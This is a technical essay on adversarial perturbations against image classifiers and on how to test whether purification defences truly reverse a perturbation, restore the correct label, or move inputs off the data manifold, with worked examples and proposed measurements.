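# Testing whether adversarial defences reverse a perturbation, restore the correct output, or move the input off the data manifold

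## Adversarial perturbations and the defences that try to undo them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) labels the original "panda". When an attacker adds a faint pattern, the classifier gives a different label, although the two pictures look the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and first reported that an altered image that fools one network tends to fool others, even networks with different layers or different training data. In symbols, x is the clean input, δ is the adversarial perturbation, and x' = x + δ is the attacked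 input.

Many defences change how the classifier learns. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and put a purifier in front of it, a function meant to remove the attacker's perturbation from the input. The purifier adds a correction c to the attacked image x', so the classifier receives x' + c. A correct label alone doesn't show that the purifier removed the perturbation. The correction may have moved the image to a point that differs from both the original and the attacked image but still falls in the right class. A random change of the same size might have worked equally well. Or the attacker may have targeted the classifier alone, without knowing about the purifier.

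### How large a perturbation may be

Researchers define "slightly" by setting a limit on the size of δ and counting only attacks that stay within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so that no classifier could identify it.

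A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scale these numbers to between 0 and 1 and describe the common ways to measure a change in them. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others change.

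A common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit lets each value change by at most 8 steps, or about 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Some papers write the same limit as 8 and others as 0.031. If all 3,072 values in an image changed by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation would be √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Real attacks produce shorter perturbations, and Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured average lengths between 1.08 and 1.15 for attacks at this limit.

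Neither norm matches human perception very well. Liu and Wei give the example of an image shifted sideways by one pixel, which can be far from the original in ℓ2 distance but looks identical.

### The decision boundary and the margin

For every input a classifier computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, and an attacker has to push the input across it. The margin tells which side an input is on. Write y for the correct class and Z_i(x) for the score of class i. Then

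margin(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x), with the maximum over all classes i other than y.

A positive margin means a right answer and a negative one means a wrong answer.

The margin is measured in units of score, not as a distance in the space of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, relate the two for the simplest case, a two-class classifier with a linear score f(x) = w · x + b. The shortest path to the boundary runs along w and has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖, the size of the score divided by how steeply the score changes. In a deep network the steepness varies with the input, so two images with the same margin can lie at quite different distances from the boundary.

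Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack, which must be stated because the result depends on it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks within the 8/255 limit. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. Within the same limit, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack, and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. A stronger attack might reduce it further, so Carlini and Wagner treat such results as an upper bound on a network's robustness.

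### Smallest-change and fixed-budget attacks

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on their linear formula, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's label. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, takes the shortest step to the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The steps often converge on the boundary, so the attack finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross it. On one CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations averaged 2.3% of the length of the image's vector of pixel values.

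The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps the change small, but it aims for a particular wrong class t. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · max( max Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ ), with the inner maximum over all classes i other than t.

The first term penalises the perturbation's length. The second is a difference between scores, much like the margin, and it decreases until the score for class t exceeds every other class's score by κ. Carlini and Wagner normally set κ to zero, so the second term stops decreasing once t's score equals the highest of the others. A larger κ moves the input further into the wrong class. The weight λ balances the two terms, and a binary search finds a value just large enough for the attack to succeed.

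Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a size limit and uses what the limit allows. The attacker picks a random point within the limit and then repeats

x' ← Π( x' + a · sign(∇L(x', y)) ).

Here L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and ∇L is its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. The step size is a. The projection Π takes any value that has strayed outside the limit back to the nearest allowed one. Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a limit of 8, on the 0–255 scale. PGD doesn't stop at the boundary. It goes on raising the loss for as many steps as the attacker has chosen, and it can finish a long way into the wrong class. (Names can mislead here. The "CW" attack in Mądry and colleagues' tables is Carlini and Wagner's loss inside PGD, so it is a fixed-budget attack.)

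Where an attack stops can strongly affect how well a defence appears to work. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) attacked the inputs of an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, then added uniform random noise of up to 8/255 to the attacked images. The noise raised accuracy from 0.83% to 74.57% under DeepFool but left it at 0% under PGD. Tested against DeepFool alone, noise would look like a strong defence. DeepFool leaves its images just past the decision boundary, where a small change in almost any direction has a fair chance of bringing them back.

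### How the defences change the input

The oldest idea is to filter or compress the image, in the expectation that removing fine detail will also remove the perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried several such operations, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels per colour, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from patches. Their best version stopped 60% of strong attacks by an opponent with partial knowledge of the system. They attribute the strength of the two best methods to randomness and to steps through which an attacker can't compute a gradient. These properties explain why attacks are hard to construct, but they aren't evidence that the defence removes the perturbation.

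Generative purifiers replace the input with a nearby image that is plausible under a model of natural images. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) reserves the word "purification" for this family, though other authors also apply it to filters. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. It searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and gives the classifier that image instead of the input. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) stays closer to the input, replacing each colour value in turn with the most probable value within a fixed distance of it. The paper reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack tested, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) used an attack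 designed for this defence to cut a PixelDefend system's accuracy to 9%.

Gradient-based defences perturb the input a second time, this time to help the defender. Wu and colleagues' version, Hedge Defense, changes the incoming image to raise the loss for every class at once, because the defender doesn't know which class is right. They expect the false prediction to weaken first, because adversarial training has made the loss flatter around the true class.

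Most recent purifiers are diffusion models. Of the twenty purifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list, eleven belong to this type. A diffusion model is a network that has learned to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. In 2022 Nie, Guo and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defence called DiffPure. It begins by adding noise to the attacked image, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1:

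x(t*) = √α(t*) · x' + √(1 − α(t*)) · n.

Here n is fresh Gaussian noise, with one random value for each number in the image. The factor α(t) equals 1 at time 0 and falls as t grows, so a later t* means less image and more noise. If α(t*) were 0.9, for instance, every value would shrink to about 95% of its size and gain noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is about ten times the 8/255 limit on the 0–1 scale. Yoon and colleagues, who had added noise before purification a year earlier, explain that noise this much larger than the perturbation "screens out" the attacker's pattern.

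The model then denoises step by step from t* back to 0, and the classifier labels the result. DiffPure's denoising steps add random noise, so the same input gives a somewhat different output on each run, but this second stage also has deterministic versions. The result depends on t*, which must be large enough to remove the perturbation but not so large that the panda is lost too and the model generates a different animal. Nie and colleagues found that a fairly small t* usually works best.

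### Three claims inside one intuition

Most of these defences assume that the attack pushes an image away from natural data and that the defence brings it back. Almost any 3,072 numbers drawn at random would look like static on a screen. Natural images vary in far fewer ways, mainly because the animal can turn its head, the light can change or the camera can move. Researchers therefore usually assume that natural images lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible images, as a crumpled sheet of paper lies inside a room. The images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce form such a surface, because each one comes from a short list of numbers. A point far from the surface is off-manifold. *NAPPure* (2025) describes typical purification methods as treating attacked images as off-manifold samples and moving them towards higher probability.

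The idea that a defence undoes a perturbation often combines three different claims. The first is reversal, meaning that the correction is close to −δ, so the image returns near the clean original. The second is only that the label is right again. The third is that the output lies on or near the manifold, as a natural image would. Nie and colleagues' paper contains all three. They write of recovering the clean image, motivate the method with a theorem about the distributions of clean and attacked data, and mainly measure robust accuracy.

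If c were exactly −δ, the other two claims would follow, at least for a natural image that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The reverse inference fails, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the classifier is correct exactly when the first coordinate is positive, and the clean input is (1, 0). The smallest change that flips the label, with DeepFool's extra 2%, is δ = (−1.02, 0), which moves the input to (−0.02, 0). The correction c = (0.1, 5) then moves it to (0.08, 5), where the label is correct again. But this correction is almost at right angles to −δ, and it leaves the input about five times as far from the clean original as the attack did. If the attack had continued to (−3, 0), as PGD might, the same correction would have left the label wrong.

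Whether an input lies on the data manifold also does not determine whether it gets the right label. Song and colleagues found that adversarial images get unusually low probability under their model of natural images. Images with random noise also fell outside the training distribution in their statistical test, but the noise harmed accuracy far less, so an input can be off-manifold and still get the right label. *NADD* (2026) illustrates the opposite case with data that form two clusters, centred at 1 and −1. After a point from the cluster at 1 picks up noise, the denoising steps carry it to the cluster at −1, so it becomes an ordinary data point in the wrong cluster.

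## Defining a restored output and choosing the test cases

*DBLP* (2025), a paper about a diffusion purifier, defines a purified image as one that closely approximates the clean image and that the classifier labels correctly. Many experiments check only the label. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples from Extracting Non-robust and Highly Predictive Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a network that estimates the perturbation in an attacked image and subtracts the estimate. This returned the classifier's accuracy to a high level on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the paper infers that the network had reproduced the true perturbation very well. The inference may be right, but the accuracy doesn't establish it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a more direct check. It recovers attacked ImageNet images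 with a second attack, then compares how far the attacked and recovered images are from the clean ones.

### What to record for each image

A test of a purifier needs four versions of every image: the clean input x, the attacked input x', the corrected input x' + c, and the anchor point, which is the purifier's output for the clean input. The experimenter should save all the class scores for each version, because the margin depends on them and can't be recovered from the label alone.

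Liu and Wei introduced the anchor point, the purifier's output on the clean image, in their analysis of diffusion purifiers, which also change clean images and so lose a little clean accuracy. Suppose a purifier removed δ completely but also shifted every image sideways by one pixel. The ℓ2 distance to the clean image could then be large enough to make the purifier look like a failure, but the purified image would coincide with the anchor point, so the attack would have no effect on the result. The anchor point also helps explain wrong answers, because if the classifier mislabels it, the purifier would have spoiled the image even without an attack.

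A purifier that uses random numbers has a different anchor point for each set of random draws. Liu and Wei compared the directions in which a diffusion purifier moved its inputs. The directions had an average correlation of 0.22 when they purified one image repeatedly with different draws, but the correlation was 0.93 when they kept the draws fixed and purified slightly different versions of the image. Comparing a corrected image from one run with an anchor point from another would therefore mostly measure the difference between the two runs. The experimenter should avoid this by saving the random seed, the number from which the program generates its draws, and reusing it for the anchor point.

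### Escape and restoration

f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, and y is the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so "the attacker's label" then means the wrong label the classifier gives to the attacked input x'. An attacked input escapes if the correction c removes the attacker's label, so that f(x' + c) ≠ f(x'). The correction restores the output only if f(x' + c) = y.

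A defence that restores the correct label also makes the input escape the wrong class the attack put it in. With only two classes, the converse is also true, because the only other class is the correct one. With more classes, an input can escape one wrong class and land in another. For example, if an attack changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon" and the defence changes it to "sloth", the input has escaped, but an attacker who wanted any wrong label has still succeeded.

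Published success rates can hide this difference. Wang and colleagues' formulas count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the label differs from y, but a targeted attack only when the label is the one the attacker chose. By the targeted formula, the sloth counts as a failed attack. A defence could therefore cut the success rate of targeted attacks to zero without restoring any correct labels.

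A defence can change an adversarial input's label but rarely restore the correct one. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) tested a defence that attacks the input again until its label changes. On CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label for only about 12% of images when the original attack was a one-step attack targeting the class that the model ranked fifth.

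Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, wrote down a formula for restoration. They printed attacked images on paper, photographed the printouts with a phone, and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier. They wanted to know how many attacks would survive the process. In the notation used here, their measure is

recovery rate = (number of images with f(x) = y, f(x') ≠ y and f(x' + c) = y) / (number of images with f(x) = y and f(x') ≠ y).

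Kurakin and colleagues called this measure the "destruction rate" because the camera destroys the attack. The name is stronger than the formula justifies, since the formula only compares labels and doesn't measure whether the perturbation is still in the picture.

The definition of a restored label needs to state whether the correct class must rank first. ImageNet researchers often report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five highest scores. In one of the photograph experiments, which used a single-step attack with a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the correct class returned to first place for 14.6% of the images and to the top five for 70.8%.

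### One attack and four corrected points

A small example lets us calculate everything exactly. Let each input have three coordinates (u, v, w), and let natural data lie on the first axis, where v and w are both zero. The margin of the correct class is u + 4v, and w has no effect on the classifier.

The clean input is (1, 0, 0), with a margin of 1. The attacker adds δ = (−0.1, −0.4, 0), which moves the input to (0.9, −0.4, 0). The margin there is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7, so the label is wrong. The perturbation δ points in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. It has a length of 0.41 and leaves the input 0.40 from the manifold.

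Now suppose that four different defences each produce a different corrected point.

| Corrected point | Margin | Cosine of c with −δ | Distance to the clean point | Distance to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), exact reversal | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0, 0), projection | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (0.9, −0.2, 0.8), right label but off-manifold | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0), on-manifold but wrong | −0.5 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 0 |

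For the off-manifold point, subtracting the attacked input from the corrected one gives c = (0, 0.2, 0.8). Its dot product with −δ = (0.1, 0.4, 0) is 0.08. Dividing by the two lengths, 0.825 and 0.412, gives a cosine of 0.24.

The first three rows would all count equally as successes in a recovery rate, although something quite different happens to the input in each. Projection moves the attacked input to the nearest point on the manifold. It removes the part of δ pointing away from the axis and keeps the part along it, because a shift along the axis leads to another natural input. Its cosine is almost as high as exact reversal's, and only the remaining distance of 0.10 to the clean point distinguishes the two. If the attacker had moved the input only along the axis, projection would have changed nothing.

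A small part of the correction restores the off-manifold point's label. The step of 0.2 along the second axis raises the margin by 0.8, from −0.7 to 0.1. The step of 0.8 along the third axis doesn't affect the label, but it leaves the input twice as far from the clean point as the attack did. Something similar can happen with real objects. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes printed patches whose patterns make an object easier for a classifier to recognise. Taping a patch to a toy racing car raised the share of poses in which an ImageNet classifier identified it correctly from 22% to 83%. The patch improved classification without making the car look much more like an ordinary car.

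The last row describes an ordinary natural input from the wrong side of the boundary. A diffusion purifier that adds too much noise can produce such points, and *NADD* reports that wrong labels then become more common. Whether such a point has escaped depends on which wrong class now has the highest score. The negative margin doesn't show this, which is another reason to save all the scores.

### What each explanation predicts

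A correct label can return for several reasons, and the other measurements should differ depending on the reason. In the following table, a "matched random change" is a random change of the same length as c, and an "informed attacker" is someone who designs the attack with knowledge of the defence.

| Why the label came back | Cosine of c with −δ | Distance to the clean input | Matched random change | Distance to the manifold | Informed attacker |
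|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction reversed δ | Near 1 | Near 0 | Restores far fewer labels | Returns to the clean level | Fails, if the defence can reverse the new attack too |
| The correction projected the input onto the manifold | High if δ points mostly off the manifold | Shrinks to the part of δ that lies along the manifold | Restores far fewer labels | Returns to about the clean level | Can still succeed by moving along the manifold |
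| The correction pushed the input across the boundary by another route | Low, though usually above 0 | May grow | Restores fewer labels | May grow | No firm prediction |
| The attacked input lay just past the boundary | Any value | Any value | Restores about as many labels | Any value | Succeeds by pushing further |
| The attack missed the defended system | Any value | Any value | No firm prediction | Any value | Succeeds far more often |

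The table has no column for the recovery rate because the label returns under all five explanations. More than one explanation can hold at once. For example, if an attack stops at the decision boundary, a random change would restore many labels even if the purifier does reverse the perturbation. The comparison with random changes is therefore most informative when the attack has pushed the input well into the wrong class.

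The meaning of a cosine depends on the input's dimension. A value of 0.24 is a weak match in three dimensions but would be much higher than chance in an image with 3,072 values. The distance column is easiest to interpret for purifiers that leave clean inputs unchanged. For any other purifier, the table should also give the distance to the anchor point.

### Counting recoveries and harm

The recovery rate covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, so it doesn't show how the defence affects the rest. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 images. The undefended classifier gets 950 of them right before any attack. The attack succeeds on 900 of those and fails on the other 50.

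| Group of images | Number | Right under attack, without the defence | Right under attack, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first, attack succeeds | 900 | 0 | 720 |
| Right at first, attack fails | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong from the start | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 765 |

The recovery rate is 720/900, or 80%. Accuracy under attack is lower, at 765/1,000 or 76.5%, because the total also includes images the classifier got wrong before the attack, and because the defence caused errors on 5 of the 50 images that the classifier had got right despite the attack. If 120 of the 180 unrecovered images had moved to some third class, the escape rate would be 840/900, or 93%. A paper could report any of these three percentages for the same defence.

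These percentages cover only attacked inputs. Suppose the defended system classifies 890 of the 1,000 clean images correctly, so clean accuracy falls from 95% to 89%. The defence must have caused errors on at least 60 images that the system had classified correctly before, or on 70 if it also corrected 10 of the original errors.

Whether the defence improves overall accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If a share p of inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is 95 − 90p per cent without the defence and 89 − 12.5p per cent with it. The two are equal when p is about 0.077, so the defence causes more errors than it prevents if fewer than about one input in thirteen is attacked.

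The photographs taken by Kurakin and colleagues show the same kinds of effect in real data. In one experiment, they used a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 16 on about 100 randomly chosen images, then photographed printouts of the results. The recovery rate was 12.5%, but accuracy on the attacked images barely changed, from 36.3% before the photographs to 36.4% after them. Photographing the printouts must therefore have made about as many correct outputs wrong as it restored.

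They also ran experiments using only images that the classifier got right when clean and confidently wrong when attacked. With the same one-step attack, photographing restored 5.1% of the attacked images but reduced accuracy on the clean ones from 100% to 81.8%, so as a defence the camera would have done more harm than good on those images.

A subtler attack, which moved each image towards the class the model scored as least likely while changing no colour value by more than 2, gave almost the opposite result. The classifier was right on 93.1% of the photographs of attacked images and 92.2% of the photographs of clean images, which serve as the baseline. Since accuracy was about the same on both sets, the remaining errors probably came mostly from printing and photographing the images rather than from the attack.

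### Which images to keep

The recovery rate should include only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that papers differ on this. Some call an input adversarial whenever the classifier labels it differently from the original, even if the original label was wrong. Under that definition, if a classifier mistakes a clean picture of a panda for a bear, an attack that changes the label to "panda" succeeds, and a defence that brings back "bear" restores the original output. In the invented count, adding the 50 original errors to the attack's successes would lower the recovery rate from 80% to 75.8%.

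When Wang and colleagues compare several systems, they go further and keep only images that every system classifies correctly before the attack, so that they don't count an existing error as a successful attack. This suits their question of whether an attack built against one defence also works against others. But it would hide part of the answer in a test of what a purifier does to images, because if each system is a purifier plus a classifier, the rule removes every image that the purifier causes the classifier to get wrong without an attack. An experimenter who uses such a subset should therefore also report clean accuracy on the full set, with and without the purifier.

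Filtering by confidence can raise or lower the recovery rate. For Kurakin and colleagues' selected images, the model also had to give its top answer a probability of at least 0.8. For the one-step attack with a limit of 16, the recovery rate was 12.5% on randomly chosen images and 5.1% on the selected ones. For an attack that took many small steps within the same limit, it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. The researchers suggest that many-step attacks often achieve high confidence through delicate patterns that are lost when the image is photographed. Each experiment used only about 100 images, so small differences could be due to chance, but the direction of the effect clearly differed between the two attacks.

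### Which attacks to use

A test should include both smallest-change and fixed-budget attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference as a trade-off. An attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong and the perturbation to be small, but improving one usually worsens the other.

The three-dimensional example shows why the choice of attack affects the recovery rate. Its attack moved the input 1.7 times as far as necessary to change the label. DeepFool, which goes only 2% further than necessary, would have stopped at about (0.94, −0.24, 0), where the margin is −0.02. A correction of 0.01 along the second axis would raise this margin to 0.02 and restore the label. The same correction to the example's attacked input, (0.9, −0.4, 0), would leave the margin at −0.66. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between DeepFool and PGD in their experiment with random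 noise.

Smallest-change attacks are still useful for showing how a defence copes with the smallest perturbations that work, but their results shouldn't be averaged with those of fixed-budget attacks. According to Cinà and colleagues, researchers usually judge fixed-budget attacks by how often they succeed within the limit, and smallest-change attacks by the mean or median size of the perturbation. These measures can't be compared directly. In a recovery test, a simple remedy is to record the length of δ and the margin at x' for every image, and report the recovery rate separately for inputs just past the boundary and inputs deep in the wrong class. As the margin at x' gets worse, the recovery rate should fall only a little if the defence reverses perturbations, but steeply if it depends on attacks that stop early.

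The attack software is also worth checking. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found programming errors in five cases. They also found that different versions of the same attack can give significantly different results. Many implementations return the last point the search reached, even when an earlier point was better. A weak implementation can distort a recovery rate unnoticed, because the formula leaves out every image on which the attack fails. The remaining images were the easiest to attack. Many of them probably started close to the boundary, and they may also be the easiest to restore.

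## Measuring whether the correction reverses the perturbation

A correction reverses the perturbation if it is close to −δ. To find out how close it is, an experimenter can split it into two parts:

c = −aδ + r, where r is perpendicular to δ.

The number a is the fraction of the perturbation δ that the correction removes. It is 1 if the correction removes all of δ, above 1 if the correction overshoots, and negative if the correction pushes the input further in the attacker's direction. The vector r is the part of the correction perpendicular to δ, which neither undoes the perturbation nor adds to it.

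Taking the dot product of both sides with δ gives the value of a, because r · δ = 0:

a = −(c · δ) / ‖δ‖² = ‖c‖ cos θ / ‖δ‖.

Here θ is the angle between c and −δ, so cos θ is their cosine similarity. The sideways part is the remainder, r = c + aδ.

### When the corrected input is closer to the original

After the correction, the input differs from the clean original by δ + c, which equals (1 − a)δ + r. These two pieces are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

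distance² = (1 − a)²‖δ‖² + ‖r‖².

In terms of the angle, the same quantity is ‖δ‖² + ‖c‖² − 2‖δ‖‖c‖ cos θ. Before the correction, the squared distance was ‖δ‖². The correction therefore brings the input closer to the original only if

‖c‖ < 2‖δ‖ cos θ.

Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a correction longer than 2‖δ‖ can't bring the input closer to the original, whatever its direction. This gives a quick check that needs only the two lengths. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.1, which is typical at the 8/255 limit, any correction longer than 2.2 leaves the image further from the original than the attack did.

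Suppose that ‖δ‖ = 1, ‖c‖ = 2 and the cosine is 0.4. Then a = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the correction removes 80% of the perturbation. But the correction's squared length is 4, and only 0.64 of that is along δ. The other 3.36 is sideways. The squared distance to the original is 0.2² + 3.36 = 3.40, so the input ends 1.84 from the original, when the attack had left it only 1 away.

A shorter correction in the same direction would bring the input closer to the clean input. For a given angle, the best length is ‖δ‖ cos θ, which leaves a distance of ‖δ‖ sin θ between the two. The next table gives the limits for several cosines, with lengths and distances as multiples of ‖δ‖.

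| Cosine of c with −δ | Share of c's squared length along δ | Closest the input can get to the original | Length above which c moves the input further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.995 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.14 | 1.98 |

To halve the distance between the perturbed input and the original, a correction must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with the reverse of the perturbation and be about the right length. A correction with a cosine of 0.7 can't halve the distance, whatever its length.

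If a purifier also alters clean images, the experimenter subtracts from c the correction that the purifier makes to the clean input, using the same random draws for both corrections. Adding δ to the result gives exactly the difference between the corrected input and the anchor point, so the same formulas measure how much of the perturbation survives purification.

### The chance level of the cosine

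Two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper about search systems, derives the exact distribution of the cosine between them. In d dimensions, the density at a cosine of z is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

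*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) shows that the standard deviation follows from symmetry. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in a random direction each averages 1/d. Products of two different coordinates average zero, because flipping the sign of one coordinate gives an equally likely vector. The squared cosine with any fixed direction therefore averages 1/d. The same argument applies to a vector of random plus and minus signs, so the chance level is the same for a change that randomly shifts each colour value up or down by a fixed amount.

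For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and the standard deviation is 0.018. For 224×224 colour images, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, d is 150,528 and the standard deviation is 0.0026. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore 5.5 standard deviations above chance on CIFAR-10 and nearly 39 on the larger images.

Such a cosine is good evidence that the correction's direction is related to the perturbation, but it doesn't show that the correction undoes much of it. The share of the correction's squared length that lies along δ is the square of the cosine, here 1%. That is about thirty times the 0.03% expected from a random correction to a CIFAR-10 image, but the other 99% is perpendicular to δ. If such a correction were ten times as long as δ, it would have a = 1 and remove the whole perturbation, but it would leave the input almost ten times as far from the original as the attack did.

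Averaging over many images makes even smaller cosines statistically significant. Over 1,000 independent CIFAR-10 images, the mean cosine of random corrections would have a standard deviation of 0.0006. A measured mean of 0.002 would be clearly above chance but have no practical importance.

Real corrections and perturbations are less varied than random directions, which can raise the chance level. *Axis Tour* (2024) derives the same 1/√d, assuming no single coordinate dominates the dot product. If the attack and the correction both change only the same 10 × 10-pixel patch, only 300 values contribute to the dot product, and the standard deviation rises from 0.018 to 0.058.

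Measuring the chance level is safer than assuming it. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares 10,000 random pairs of vectors with 300 coordinates each. One divided by the variance of their cosines is about 310, close to the 300 that theory predicts. With images, the experimenter can pair each correction with the perturbation of a different image and measure the variance of those cosines. If the same calculation gave 300 for CIFAR-10 corrections, they would behave as if they had 300 dimensions instead of 3,072. The mean cosine of the mismatched pairs also matters, because it may not be zero.

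### The change in margin

The experimenter should also record how the correction changes the classifier's margin, margin(x' + c) − margin(x'). For a short correction, this is approximately the dot product of c with the margin's gradient at x'. To help locate the cause of a recovery, the experimenter can apply the correction's two components, −aδ and r, separately to the attacked input and measure the margin after each. If −aδ alone restores the correct label and r alone doesn't, the reversal explains the recovery. In a deep network, the two changes in margin may not add up to the change from the full correction, so the margin after the full correction is worth recording as well.

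In the earlier three-coordinate example, the margin was u + 4v and the perturbation was (−0.1, −0.4, 0). The correction (0, 0.2, 0.8) restored the label but doubled the distance to the clean point. Here a is 0.47, and −aδ alone raises the margin by the full 0.8. The sideways part does not change the margin, because the attack followed the steepest direction and this classifier is linear. Removing 41% of the perturbation would have been enough to restore the label.

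Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, use a linear model to compare two ways of removing half of a perturbation, which are halving the change to every value and removing the change completely from half of the values. They calculate that, on average, the perturbation keeps half of its effect on the model's output either way. In both cases a is 0.5. But halving every change gives a cosine of 1 and leaves half the original distance, whereas removing the change from half of the values gives a cosine of 0.71 and leaves 71% of the distance, if the attack changed every value by the same amount. Two corrections can therefore have the same effect on the margin but differ in how well they restore the image.

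In the same model, small residues can matter because many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. The largest change an attack can make to the output is the perturbation limit times the average size of a weight times the number of input values, which here is 150,528. If a purifier reduces every change from 16 steps to 1, the residue keeps a sixteenth of the original effect. Liu, Lian and colleagues conclude that a purifier needs to remove the perturbation completely. In this model, however, partial removal can be enough, because the correct label returns as soon as the margin is positive.

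### Residues that grow inside the network

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found that a denoiser could remove most of a perturbation without improving accuracy. They placed denoising networks in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They trained each denoiser on 210,000 attacked images, made from 30,000 originals, to bring the colour values close to those of the clean image. They tested on 10,000 other images, with attacks that did not take the denoiser into account.

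They compared an autoencoder with their own U-net. The autoencoder compresses the image into a code and rebuilds it, which loses fine detail. The U-net has extra connections that carry this detail past the compression, and it estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the image. The distances in the following table are based on absolute differences in colour values between the denoised and clean images. The attack limits are on the 0–255 scale.

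| Denoiser | Distance, limit 4 | Accuracy, limit 4 | Distance, limit 16 | Accuracy, limit 16 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |

At a perturbation limit of 16, the U-net cut the distance to the clean image by 62%, but accuracy fell slightly. The autoencoder raised accuracy from 14.5% to 51.4% at a limit of 4, even though it doubled the distance. Ranking these denoisers by distance would put them in the wrong order for accuracy under attack.

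To find the cause, Liao and colleagues tracked the difference that remained after denoising through the classifier for 30 attacked images. At each layer, they divided the size of the difference between the denoised and clean images' activations (the numbers the layer passes on) by the size of the clean activations. This ratio was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the ratio for an untreated attack and much larger than the ratio for random noise. They called this the error amplification effect. Such growth compounds, so if each of 20 layers increased the ratio by 20%, it would end up 38 times as large. Random noise probably grows less because it spreads over all directions, while the difference left after denoising still lies partly in directions that the attack used for their effect on the classifier.

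Part of the explanation may simply be the size of the remaining distance. After the U-net processed the stronger attack, this distance was 0.0164, almost as large as the weaker attack's entire perturbation of 0.0177, which was enough to cut accuracy to 14.5%.
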